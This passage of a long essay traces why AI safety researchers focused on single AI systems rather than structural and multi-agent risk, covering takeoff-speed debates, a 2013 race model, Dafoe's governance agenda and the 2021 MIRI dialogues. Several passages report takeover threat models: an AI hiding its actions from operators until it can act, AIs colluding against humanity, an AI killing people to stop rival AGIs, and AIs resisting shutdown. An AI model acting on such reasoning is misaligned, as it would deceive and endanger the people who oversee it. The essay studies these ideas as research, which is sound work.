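Amodei and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot example, attended the 2013 meeting as critics. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could start as a mess of rough methods and later turn itself into something like a utility maximizer, and both disagreed. MIRI's summary (2014) also records Steinhardt's view that AIs below human level wouldn't have a huge impact on the development of later ones, which leaves little room for recursive self-improvement to start early. In notes from another conversation (MIRI 2014), Steinhardt said he would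 motivate safety research by pointing to badly engineered systems that people increasingly rely on. This is close to the case he and his co-authors made in 2016, so they had at least one reason for safety research that didn't depend on a fast takeoff.

Amodei and Steinhardt may still have taken something from the debate. Yudkowsky's example at the 2013 meeting was an AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness, and they found that class of failures implausible. Three years later they wrote about a robot that blinds itself so that it won't see any mess, a much smaller failure of the same kind. MIRI could have influenced them, or they could have come across the problem in their own field.

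In their 2016 agenda, Amodei and colleagues found a sizable body of earlier machine learning research on safe experimentation and on systems that move to unfamiliar surroundings. Researchers had studied those problems for ordinary engineering reasons, and would probably have continued without MIRI. Amodei and colleagues found less earlier work on side effects and on systems that exploit a badly chosen objective. Those problems are the closest to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been warning about, so that part of the agenda is the most likely to have come from them.

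## Whether work on structural risk followed the shift to continuous takeoff

If researchers inherited their focus on single systems from people who expected a fast local takeoff, more of them should have studied other problems once that expectation weakened. The dates seem to fit, since many researchers lost confidence in a sudden takeoff between about 2018 and 2020, and several of the best-known works on structural risk and on groups of AIs come from the same years.

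If the maximizer model caused the focus instead, interest in groups should have grown when people stopped picturing AI as one agent with one goal, whatever they thought about takeoff speed. On the prerequisite view, opinions about takeoff should have mattered little. Work on groups should have grown as researchers came closer to aligning one system, or as the field got large enough to study several problems at once.

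Expectations of an explosion in AI research then returned in 2025 and 2026. If the takeoff diagnosis is right, work on structural risk and on groups of AIs should have shrunk again, or at least become a smaller share of AI safety work.

### What changed people's minds

Two critiques of fast takeoff came out within a day of each other in February 2018: Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" and Katja Grace's article for the research group AI Impacts. Fourteen months later, Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, called both forceful and well received. Gloor hadn't found a convincing reply, or any reply by an established researcher that was longer than a comment, and was giving fast takeoff less weight the longer that remained the case.

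Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would transform the world almost as much, with nearly the same effect on economic growth and military power. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed radically. Christiano thought this pattern had held up very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

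He also replied to the main arguments for a jump. People often say that an AI will take off once it can improve itself, but he answered that a slightly worse AI would improve itself too, more slowly. An AI that makes research ten times as fast would come after one that makes it twice as fast. Others expected a jump when developers scale up a trained system, and he pointed out that somebody would have trained a smaller version first.

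Christiano thought the best argument for fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, yet only humans have changed the planet. He answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so general problem-solving was largely a side effect that could change abruptly. AI developers want their systems to be useful at every stage, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly.

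Yudkowsky disputed the second step when he and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021. He argued that a system can be nearly as advanced as its successor and have almost none of the successor's effect. For example, an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, whereas an AI that can hide everything can act. Another of his examples is an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, which makes little difference if approval takes months. These examples show that Christiano's second step can fail, but not that it usually will.

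People disagreed about how much the takeoff debate mattered for research. One participant in a later discussion said that a substantial share of the field's resources seemed to depend on MIRI's arguments for fast takeoff. A critic of Christiano's essay expected that settling the debate would have few implications for safety work, because even Christiano's continuous takeoff was much faster than any mainstream forecast.

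### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts also looked for jumps in the history of technology. It put its *Discontinuous progress investigation* online in 2015, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported the results for 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

Grace found ten events that each clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead of its expected course. Five more each put a trend between 10 and 100 years ahead. Another 48 each put a trend at least 10 years ahead, but the data were so patchy or irregular that these jumps weren't very surprising.

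Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed couldn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Steady progress in range and speed therefore produced a sudden drop in crossing time. This is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky had in mind, although aeroplanes reached it through ordinary engineering, not self-improvement.

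About a third of the trends in Grace's study had at least one large, clear jump, and such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress measured. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked many of the trends after someone suggested they might contain a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big jumps. If a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share with jumps is 4 in 50, or 8 percent, and the writer suspected that even this was too high. Neither of the two AI trends in Grace's study, chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump.

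Grace concluded that large jumps were not very common, but more common than she had thought. She also noticed that they often came with a lasting change in the pace of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

These counts therefore do not explain why researchers turned against fast takeoff. They moved Grace slightly the other way, and they came out in April 2020, after much of the change in opinion had already happened. The arguments from 2018 are more likely to have mattered.

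### How many researchers changed their minds

The best numbers come from a survey of people at leading AI safety and governance organizations, together with some independent researchers. The organizers wrote to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it.

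In one scenario, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In a second, AIs accidentally learn to seek influence, and in a third, they pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The other two scenarios were war and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and "other scenarios" got 20 percent.

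Of those who replied, 69 percent said they now gave the *Superintelligence* scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. This is good evidence of a broad change, but it doesn't show that they had become less worried about fast takeoff. The probabilities of all the scenarios must add up to 100 percent, so anyone who assigns some probability to a new scenario has to lower some of the others. Suppose a researcher gives the *Superintelligence* scenario 60 percent, then hears a convincing story about war and gives that 20 percent. If everything else shrinks in proportion, the *Superintelligence* scenario falls to 48 percent, even though the researcher's opinion of takeoff hasn't changed.

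Causation could therefore have run the other way. New work on war and competition may have made the single-AI scenario look less important. The organizers raised this possibility, and wrote that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

People disagreed somewhat about how much had changed. The philosopher William MacAskill said on a podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer relied on Bostrom's arguments. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that people had lost confidence only in a sudden jump. It quotes Christiano's view that safety researchers roughly agreed about what would happen once AI reached human level, when progress would probably already have exploded, and disagreed mainly about what would happen before then.

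The shift to continuous takeoff fits awkwardly with the takeoff diagnosis, because the diagnosis depends on one project outgrowing everyone else, while the 2018 debate was mostly about whether progress would come in jumps. The two questions are connected, since one project is less likely to outgrow the world if its rivals already have slightly weaker versions of the same system. But someone could accept everything in "Takeoff speeds" and still expect one project to outgrow the rest eventually.

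### A race model from 2013

FHI researchers were studying structural risk well before opinion changed, and they assumed that one project would win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, October 2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

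Suppose there are *n* teams, none of which knows anyone's ability, including its own. If they all choose the same *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

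*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

When *μ* is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible ability to the highest. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 42% |
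| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 60% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them make disaster more likely, as one would expect. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about rivals does too. If the leading team knows that a rival is close behind, it cuts precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know where its rivals stand has less to gain from cutting them.

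This is structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe later used the term. A single team that took every precaution would often lose to a less careful one. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects, none of which involves the design of an AI.

Yet Armstrong and colleagues assumed in their model that the first AI would be very powerful, so only the winning team's precautions count. Bostrom, who was finishing *Superintelligence* at about this time, expected a decisive lead but still studied the incentives of the people competing for it. If anything, that expectation made the incentives more important, because teams have more reason to take risks when the winner gets everything.

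### Dafoe's agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out a much larger programme. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led a new centre on AI governance at FHI, completed a first draft in July 2017, seven months before Christiano's essay, and released the full version in August 2018. He had already called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" in a 2017 talk in Boston.

The published agenda names four sources of catastrophe. Only one, that someone could build a superhuman system with the wrong goals, is mainly about a single AI. Governments could also use surveillance and autonomous weapons to make dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. AI could give a country reason to start a preventive war, or make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage. Competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value in order to survive.

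Dafoe took no firm position on takeoff, but he made it the first technical question in the agenda because other questions depend on it. If AI suddenly became much better at nearly everything, he wrote, studying which abilities would come first would be of little use. He cited Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MIRI in support of the view that progress would be rapid and general, and Hanson, Christiano and Grace against it.

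Dafoe also motivated the work with a scenario that a believer in fast takeoff could accept. In it, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could produce superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion and possibly AI research within 6 to 24 months. Dafoe asked what the laboratory, governments and everyone else would need to have prepared. So the published version of his agenda included the new arguments against fast takeoff, but they can't have been his reason for starting it.

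### The reasons behind the later work

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structural risk to a policy audience without mentioning takeoff. They focused on how AI changes the choices of competent, well-meaning people. For example, AI might help a country find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. The rival could then fear losing its ability to retaliate, and even a government that only wanted to defend itself might strike first in a crisis. This could happen without any AI malfunctioning or being used in the fighting.

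Governments had announced billions of dollars in funding for AI and adopted nearly 20 national plans in about a year. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote partly because they thought the people advising these governments were looking at too narrow a range of problems. They wanted to involve more historians and social scientists, who often study how wars and climate change can come about without anyone wanting them.

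The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had a different motive. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* explains that the organization wants to prevent suffering on a cosmic scale and considers AIs that deliberately cause suffering one of the largest risks. An AI might do this to carry out a threat against another AI whose goals include people's welfare. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, laid out CLR's plan for preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems, drawing on game theory and international relations.

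Conflict between AIs requires at least two powerful ones, so the agenda would be much less useful if one AI immediately outgrew the rest. But quick progress can make conflict more likely. International relations scholars have long studied why a country that expects to be weaker later may fight now, even though both sides would be better off with a settlement.

Suppose two AIs will divide 100 units of resources next year, and a war at any time would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. Today they are evenly matched, so each can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 from a war. If one AI's chance of winning will fall to 10 percent by next year, its rival could then expect 72 from a war and wouldn't have to leave it more than 28. The weakening AI does better by attacking now, unless its rival can commit to a better offer. If its chance will fall only to 40 percent, the rival could expect just 48 from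 a war and might leave it as much as 52, so peace is possible. A researcher who expects rapid but uneven progress therefore has more reason to study commitments between AIs.

The last of these works, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, appeared in December 2020. Dafoe wrote it with several colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. They argued that people need to cooperate in everything from driving on a motorway to keeping the peace, and that AIs need the same skills because they play a growing part in people's lives. Their argument rests on the spread of AI, so it would apply whether or not a takeoff happened.

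None of these explanations makes continuous takeoff the main reason for the work. But Dafoe explicitly connected the two in a 2020 essay on priorities. He wrote that the more someone worries about a machine gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially through rapid self-improvement beginning soon, the more sense it makes to focus on technical safety and the groups most likely to build that machine. In his view, someone who expects a diverse "ecology" of AI systems, or who thinks of AI as a general technology like electricity, should study a much wider range of problems and involve more social scientists.

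Dafoe was giving advice, not describing how anyone had chosen a problem. Still, he had more influence than almost anyone on research into structural risk, and he thought expectations about takeoff should affect how people divide their attention. He thought the uncertainty justified working on all of these problems.

### Rival people and rival AIs

Structural risk covers two subjects, and the takeoff diagnosis applies to them differently. Armstrong and colleagues modelled people competing to build the first powerful AI, and that competition matters a great deal if the winner will take everything. Clifton asked how powerful AIs would treat each other afterwards, which hardly matters if there will be only one.

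Expecting a fast local takeoff should therefore have discouraged work on relations among AIs but not work on relations among their builders, which it might even have encouraged. The dates fit this corrected account better. The race model and the first draft of Dafoe's agenda, which came before the change of opinion, are largely about people and institutions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* and Clifton's agenda, which all came out in 2020, give much more attention to AIs dealing with other AIs.

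I wouldn't put much weight on a pattern in five documents, though, particularly when I sorted them after seeing their dates.

 

The Center on Long-Term Risk is one exception. As early as 2014 it had published Tomasik's expectation of a soft takeoff, so its interest in conflict among AIs may not have come from a change of mind in 2018.

### What else happened in those years

Research on AI governance was growing quickly for separate reasons. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said that almost a dozen people had recently come together in his centre at FHI. The centre's annual report, GovAI (2018), described the whole field as in its infancy and thanked three funders, including the Open Philanthropy Project. A group of political scientists with money to hire will produce work on rivalry and institutions, whatever its members think about takeoff. It is less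 clear why the funders wanted such a group. They may have been responding to AI's growing political importance, or they may have shared other people's doubts in the field that a single project would be decisive.

Machine learning researchers also had their own reasons to study groups of AIs. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of AIs in a simple game where both collected apples and either could temporarily knock the other out with a beam. The AIs learned to attack more often when apples were scarce. Leibo and one of his co-authors, Thore Graepel, later helped write *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Their interest in how learning systems cooperate predated "Takeoff speeds" and didn't come from the debate over foom.

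Meanwhile, AI was visibly coming into wider use. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, for example, was a case in which commercial pressure had made a system more dangerous, and one that people could worry about without a forecast about superintelligence.

The maximizer model was losing support at about the same time. Drexler published his report in 2019, and Dafoe cited Drexler's AI services and Hanson's economy of emulated minds when he described the "ecology" of AI systems in 2020. Drexler argued mainly against the single-agent picture, and Hanson mainly against local takeoff. Either of them could have persuaded someone who became interested in groups of AIs in 2019, so we can't use the dates to distinguish the takeoff diagnosis from the maximizer diagnosis.

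### The return of the explosion

By 2025, many people again expected AI to greatly speed up AI research. The best-known account is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published that April. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within months, with a Chinese rival close behind.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, studied the mechanism more formally. It focused on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AIs do all the research using a fixed stock of computer chips, better software also means more research effort, and each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

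If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last. If the first takes a year, an endless series of doublings would take about three and a half years, though some physical limit would stop it well before then. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress slows. An explosion therefore requires *r* to be above 1.

This calculation doesn't cover how many companies take part. In another Forethought paper from 2025, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill argued that a software-only explosion would by default concentrate power in one country or company. They argued that an explosion that also required better chips and many more chip factories would spread across many countries and industries. The software-only version is close to the old idea of a local takeoff.

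In late 2026, it was still unsettled whether an intelligence explosion had begun, and Google DeepMind's statements could support either answer. In October, according to Decrypt, the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help made up for progress getting harder in other ways.

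### Structural work kept growing

If expecting an intelligence explosion draws researchers back to single systems, work on groups of AIs should have declined in these years, but there is no sign that it did. In 2025 Kulveit led a substantial paper on gradual disempowerment, Hammond led one on multi-agent risks, and Tomašev led one on networks of AGI-like agents. In 2026 Evans and colleagues called for more attention to institutions for AIs, and Großmann argued that aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough.

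This counts against the takeoff diagnosis, but less than it might seem. Nobody has counted what share of all safety research these papers represent. The field also grew a great deal, so work on groups could have increased while work on single systems increased faster. A few prominent forecasts don't show that most researchers had gone back to expecting one project to win.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that AGI may emerge from many weaker agents, and Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single gigantic mind. If people who expect a distributed takeoff write about groups while people who expect a local one write about single systems, expectations about takeoff could explain what individual researchers work on, even though both kinds of work are growing.

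But the people who revived the idea of an intelligence explosion don't fit that pattern very well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote that an explosion could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They concluded that preparing for AGI involves more than alignment, and listed new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and races to claim resources in space among the other problems. Even "AI 2027", which is largely about whether one company can align its system, has an ending in which the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal at humanity's expense.

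Most of what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for concerns people and governments, which people who expected a local takeoff always had reason to care about. Stronger evidence would be a group of researchers who expect a local takeoff but still spend their time on how AIs will treat each other. None of the researchers discussed here clearly fits that description.

The maximizer diagnosis fits the direction of change, since few people describe language models as maximizing a fixed utility function and work on groups has grown. But Drexler had made his case by 2019, and much of the growth came years later. Hammond and colleagues suggest a simpler cause, that groups of advanced AI agents were rare until recently. Once companies released agents that could work together, researchers could test how they behaved, and customers had a reason to care about the results.

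The same years also count against the strictest form of the prerequisite view. Nobody had solved alignment by 2025, so researchers who believed that work on groups of systems must wait until a single system is safe should still have been waiting. In a looser version, a larger field can divide the work, with most people studying single systems and some preparing for what comes next. That version fits the growth of both kinds of research, but it would also have fitted almost any other outcome, so the dates don't give it much support.

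## The 2021 MIRI dialogues and whether many-AI analysis matters

Publication dates seldom show why researchers took up a subject. A series of chatroom arguments about AGI provides a better record of their reasons. The arguments ran from 5 September to late November 2021, and MIRI published them almost unedited. The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff speeds, which MIRI (2021) published on 22 November, came early in the series. The last log, between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, appeared on 28 February 2022, and *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022) then invited readers to question the participants.

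Yudkowsky and Nate Soares spoke for MIRI. According to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the others included Carl Shulman of FHI, Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and Richard Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, also took part.

The participants disagreed strongly about whether to expect a fast local takeoff, but they hardly discussed whether to study many AIs. MIRI's summaries cover alignment, forecasting, evolution and coordination between the United States and China, but mention no debate about how AIs would deal with one another. If the focus on single systems depended on expecting a fast local takeoff, the participants should also have disagreed about whether to study many AIs.

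### What happens before the dangerous point

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly about what would happen before AI began to improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Christiano thought systems like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already used roughly the right technology, and that developers would make it steadily more useful by scaling it up. He guessed that the time an AI would need to foom without human help might halve each year. At that rate, an AI that could foom in a day would arrive about five years after one that could foom in a month, and the earlier one would already have done so.

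Yudkowsky expected the time to fall abruptly from "never" to something short. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small change in the multiplication factor can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

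Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer than they sounded. Yudkowsky had said that the step from below human level to far above it might take two hours or a couple of years, and Christiano expected roughly the latter. Much of the disagreement was about how far earlier systems would have changed the world by then.

Christiano expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars by then, and thought the world economy would very probably grow 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep most of the benefits out of the economy. He expected the dangerous system to be a strange prototype, perhaps built slightly outside the area getting most of the investment. He pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he said a team of about 15 people built with access to Google's chips when no comparable team was trying.

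Christiano answered that DeepMind could leap ahead because so few people had invested in Go. He first estimated that the program's successor was about five years ahead of its nearest competition, then recalculated and raised this to perhaps ten. But he didn't expect anyone to find such an easy opportunity in an industry that had already spent trillions.

This part of their argument does affect how many AIs to expect. A project on a neglected path might be alone when it succeeds, but one on a crowded path will probably have rivals close behind.

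### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano wanted to settle their disagreement with bets and offered to give a numerical forecast for almost anything. Yudkowsky found it difficult to bet because he expected some trends to break upward but couldn't say which. His most distinctive prediction would also come true only as the world ended, too late for anyone to collect on a bet.

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question on which they differed. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for secondary-school students, between 2022 and 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and work within the contest's time limits. Christiano recorded the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano also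 put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years below 4 percent.

Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so after a gold medal, someone who had trusted them equally should put about two-thirds of their trust in Yudkowsky. Without one, Christiano's share would rise only from 50 to about 52 percent. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable to shift trust by less than this.

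Yudkowsky won the bet. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported in July that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. The Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the same problems without entering. A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to "yes", with Christiano's agreement.

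Christiano had written beforehand that losing would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he also explained why the result would provide little evidence about the deeper disagreement. His theory predicted smooth progress in crowded, profitable fields, whereas few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, the work had little economic value, and there was no real trend to extrapolate.

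The medal also did not require an obvious jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) shows that the five problems both systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve. In May, for example, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a harder problem from the American olympiad. The new systems improved mainly in reliability. Neither solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule and far harder than anything AI had solved before.

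Christiano had therefore underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, but that doesn't show he was wrong about whether it improves smoothly. One commenter said they had lost track of what the bet was meant to test, because people had associated Christiano with both slow and smooth progress. Another thought most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent, so Yudkowsky's win isn't strong evidence for his theory.

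The contest is better evidence about how many companies are in the lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five problems and got the same score, and Epoch AI notes that a third company, Harmonic, solved those five with a system that writes formal proofs. If this was a jump, three companies made it at the same time.

### Yudkowsky on a world with many AIs

Yudkowsky could have had three reasons for seeing little value in studying many AIs. He might have expected one AI to outgrow the rest, many AIs to cooperate against humanity, or every developer to fail at alignment. By 2021 he relied mostly on the third reason.

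*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* records Yudkowsky's answers to questions from a mostly anonymous group in early September. He guessed that DeepMind would get AGI first, that another developer would have it within a year, and that after about two years it would start to reach Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies, which steal code from each other. He didn't expect the first project to have left everyone else behind by then.

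He had also become less certain that foom would come early. Scaling had worked so well that he could imagine AIs passing human level in interesting ways without recursive self-improvement, and staying there for a while before a foom began. He said it wasn't clear that this would help.

When someone asked Yudkowsky whether his outlook was so grim for technical or social reasons, he answered "Technical difficulties". He thought that even if a handful of projects cooperated perfectly, they couldn't align an AI powerful enough to stop someone else from building an unaligned one three months or two years later. The questioner replied that humanity's inability to agree not to build it sounded like a coordination problem. Yudkowsky said that no plausible amount of coordination would be enough, so in practice the problem was technical.

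Yudkowsky did care how many groups could build AGI. If each group that has the technology independently has an 80 percent chance of refraining from running it at a dangerous level, the chance that they all refrain is 64 percent with two groups and about 11 percent with ten. Ngo asked him about a world where only two powers, such as the United States and China, were developing AGI. According to Ngo's written summary, Yudkowsky said that people would be "VASTLY safer" if only two actors could ever build it, though he still put their chance of survival below 50 percent.

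This concern with many builders led him back to a single system. His 2006 draft focused on the first AI because it might gain an overwhelming lead. In 2021 he also wanted one very capable, aligned AI, because something had to stop the many other developers who would soon follow. MIRI's 2017 plan for ending the acute risk period had much the same purpose.

One anonymous participant suggested buying time with AIs that do well-specified tasks, with people approving each step only if they understand why it is good, and compared this to Drexler's AI services. Yudkowsky objected that AIs weak enough for people to check this way wouldn't be powerful enough to save the world, because they wouldn't prevent somebody else from building a more dangerous one. He wasn't assuming that the weaker AIs would immediately foom or conspire.

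In a separate exchange, someone asked him why widely available AI couldn't produce a balance of power that kept the law working. He answered that superintelligences could verify each other's intentions, or jointly build systems they all trusted, and would form "a natural coalition that excludes mammals", so the balance of power wouldn't include humans. The questioner compared the AIs to prosecutors and defence lawyers, who share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one client, yet mostly don't conspire against the public.

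Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008 about several AIs fooming together. But their cooperation is a disaster for people only if none of the powerful AIs cares about people, because one that did could bargain for them. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs, each with a 1 percent chance of being aligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 63 percent. If all the developers use the same method, and it either works for all of them or for none, the chance is still 1 percent. So having many AIs helps much less if developers make the same mistakes, and one aligned AI among a hundred might not get much for humanity.

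His exchange with Christiano shows most directly that his argument no longer depended on a local takeoff. After their debate, he described a world in which many companies add small innovations and nobody gets far ahead. He thought this unlikely but said he would discuss it, adding, "I do think everybody still dies in this case".

Speed still mattered to him. When he and Christiano compared AI with bioengineering a few days later, he said that much of the threat came from AI hitting harder and faster, and becoming too strong for people to correct. But a group of AIs could do that too. These remarks are better evidence of what he believed in 2021 than of why he chose to work on a single AI twenty years earlier.

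### The other participants

Christiano's answer in the same exchange comes close to stating the prerequisite view. He worried more about AI partly because alignment "is a thing, unrelated to takeoff speed". He said that killing everyone with an engineered disease would take deliberate and fairly competent malice, but that people could lose control of the future just by creating new competitors with different goals. He saw a fast takeoff mainly as a reason to prepare in advance.

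Christiano pictured more than one competitor and still considered alignment the basic problem. In these September conversations he talked a good deal about competition between companies and much less about how their AIs would treat each other, which he had argued about with Critch earlier in the year.

Critch also influenced the discussion on AGI interventions, though he appears only in its preface. He reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about cooperation between AGI developers could be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't attempt it. Yudkowsky then added that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. His pessimism was about what would happen after the technology spread further.

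Ngo doubted Yudkowsky's consequentialist model of AI. He expected narrow AIs to surpass people in many kinds of scientific research, and was optimistic about training agents on limited tasks. His question about two powers concerned governments and developers, as did a later discussion with Shulman and Yudkowsky about the United States and China. Shulman's conversation with Yudkowsky was about extrapolating trends and about AI's economic effects.

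Soares compared a plan that can hit a small, distant target to a laser that has to refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. People who try to shut an AI down or change its goals are obstacles of the same kind, so it is hard to build an AI that corrects for every obstacle except them. This difficulty lies inside one AI, and the argument doesn't depend on whether there are others.

MIRI's summaries don't attribute to Ngo, Shulman or Soares any view on whether AIs would keep each other in check. They may have thought that alignment comes first, but they may just as easily have assumed a single powerful AI, or not have been asked.

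Tallinn came closer to the subject in September. Yudkowsky had said that an AI would have reason to kill people because they might otherwise build another AGI that could cause it real problems. Tallinn hadn't considered that humans could credibly threaten an AI this way, and wondered whether they could use the threat to influence the first AI. Yudkowsky warned that some obvious ways to try this wouldn't work. Even someone who expects a single dominant AI may therefore have a reason to study how it would respond to possible rivals.

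### Smooth progress with one winner

Continuous progress may not lead to many AIs sharing power, so it isn't enough to show that researchers should study how those AIs interact. Christiano's own figures show how power could fail to spread. In one of his simple models, AI's output doubles once a year until AIs take over AI research from people. The next doublings take six months, three months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into one year.

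Suppose a rival can't copy the leader but follows the same smooth curve three months later. Each project's output is 1 when its AIs take over.

| Months since the leader's AIs took over | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 times |
| 11¾ | 48 | 3.7 | 13 times |

Both projects stay on the trend throughout. As with the 30-day lead described earlier, though, growth might reach a limit before the gap became decisive.

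Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the "AI 2027" scenario, made a historical version of this argument in 2019. He pictured a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a 30-year lead in technology during the Industrial Revolution would plausibly have been enough to take over the world. If the necessary lead shrinks by the same factor as progress speeds up, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough during a soft takeoff. Technology companies quite often have leads of that length.

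Britain industrialized first and didn't take over the world, which seems to count against Kokotajlo's view. He answered that Britain's rivals had decades to copy ideas from an entire economy, whereas a company might keep its methods secret for the few months or years of a takeoff. But copying could speed up too. If rivals copied ten times as fast, a three-year lead would shrink to less than four months. Kokotajlo later wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. His conclusion could still be right, but it depends on research speeding up more than copying does.

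Yudkowsky and Christiano had touched on the same question when they discussed Nvidia. Yudkowsky asked how the company could charge so much more for its chips than they cost to make if competition erodes leads. Christiano answered that the market had been too small for rivals to make much effort, and guessed that the lead wouldn't last. Nvidia was still the leading seller of AI chips in late 2026. This shows that heavy investment by competitors doesn't always close a gap quickly, though Nvidia's lead doesn't give it a decisive advantage over the world.

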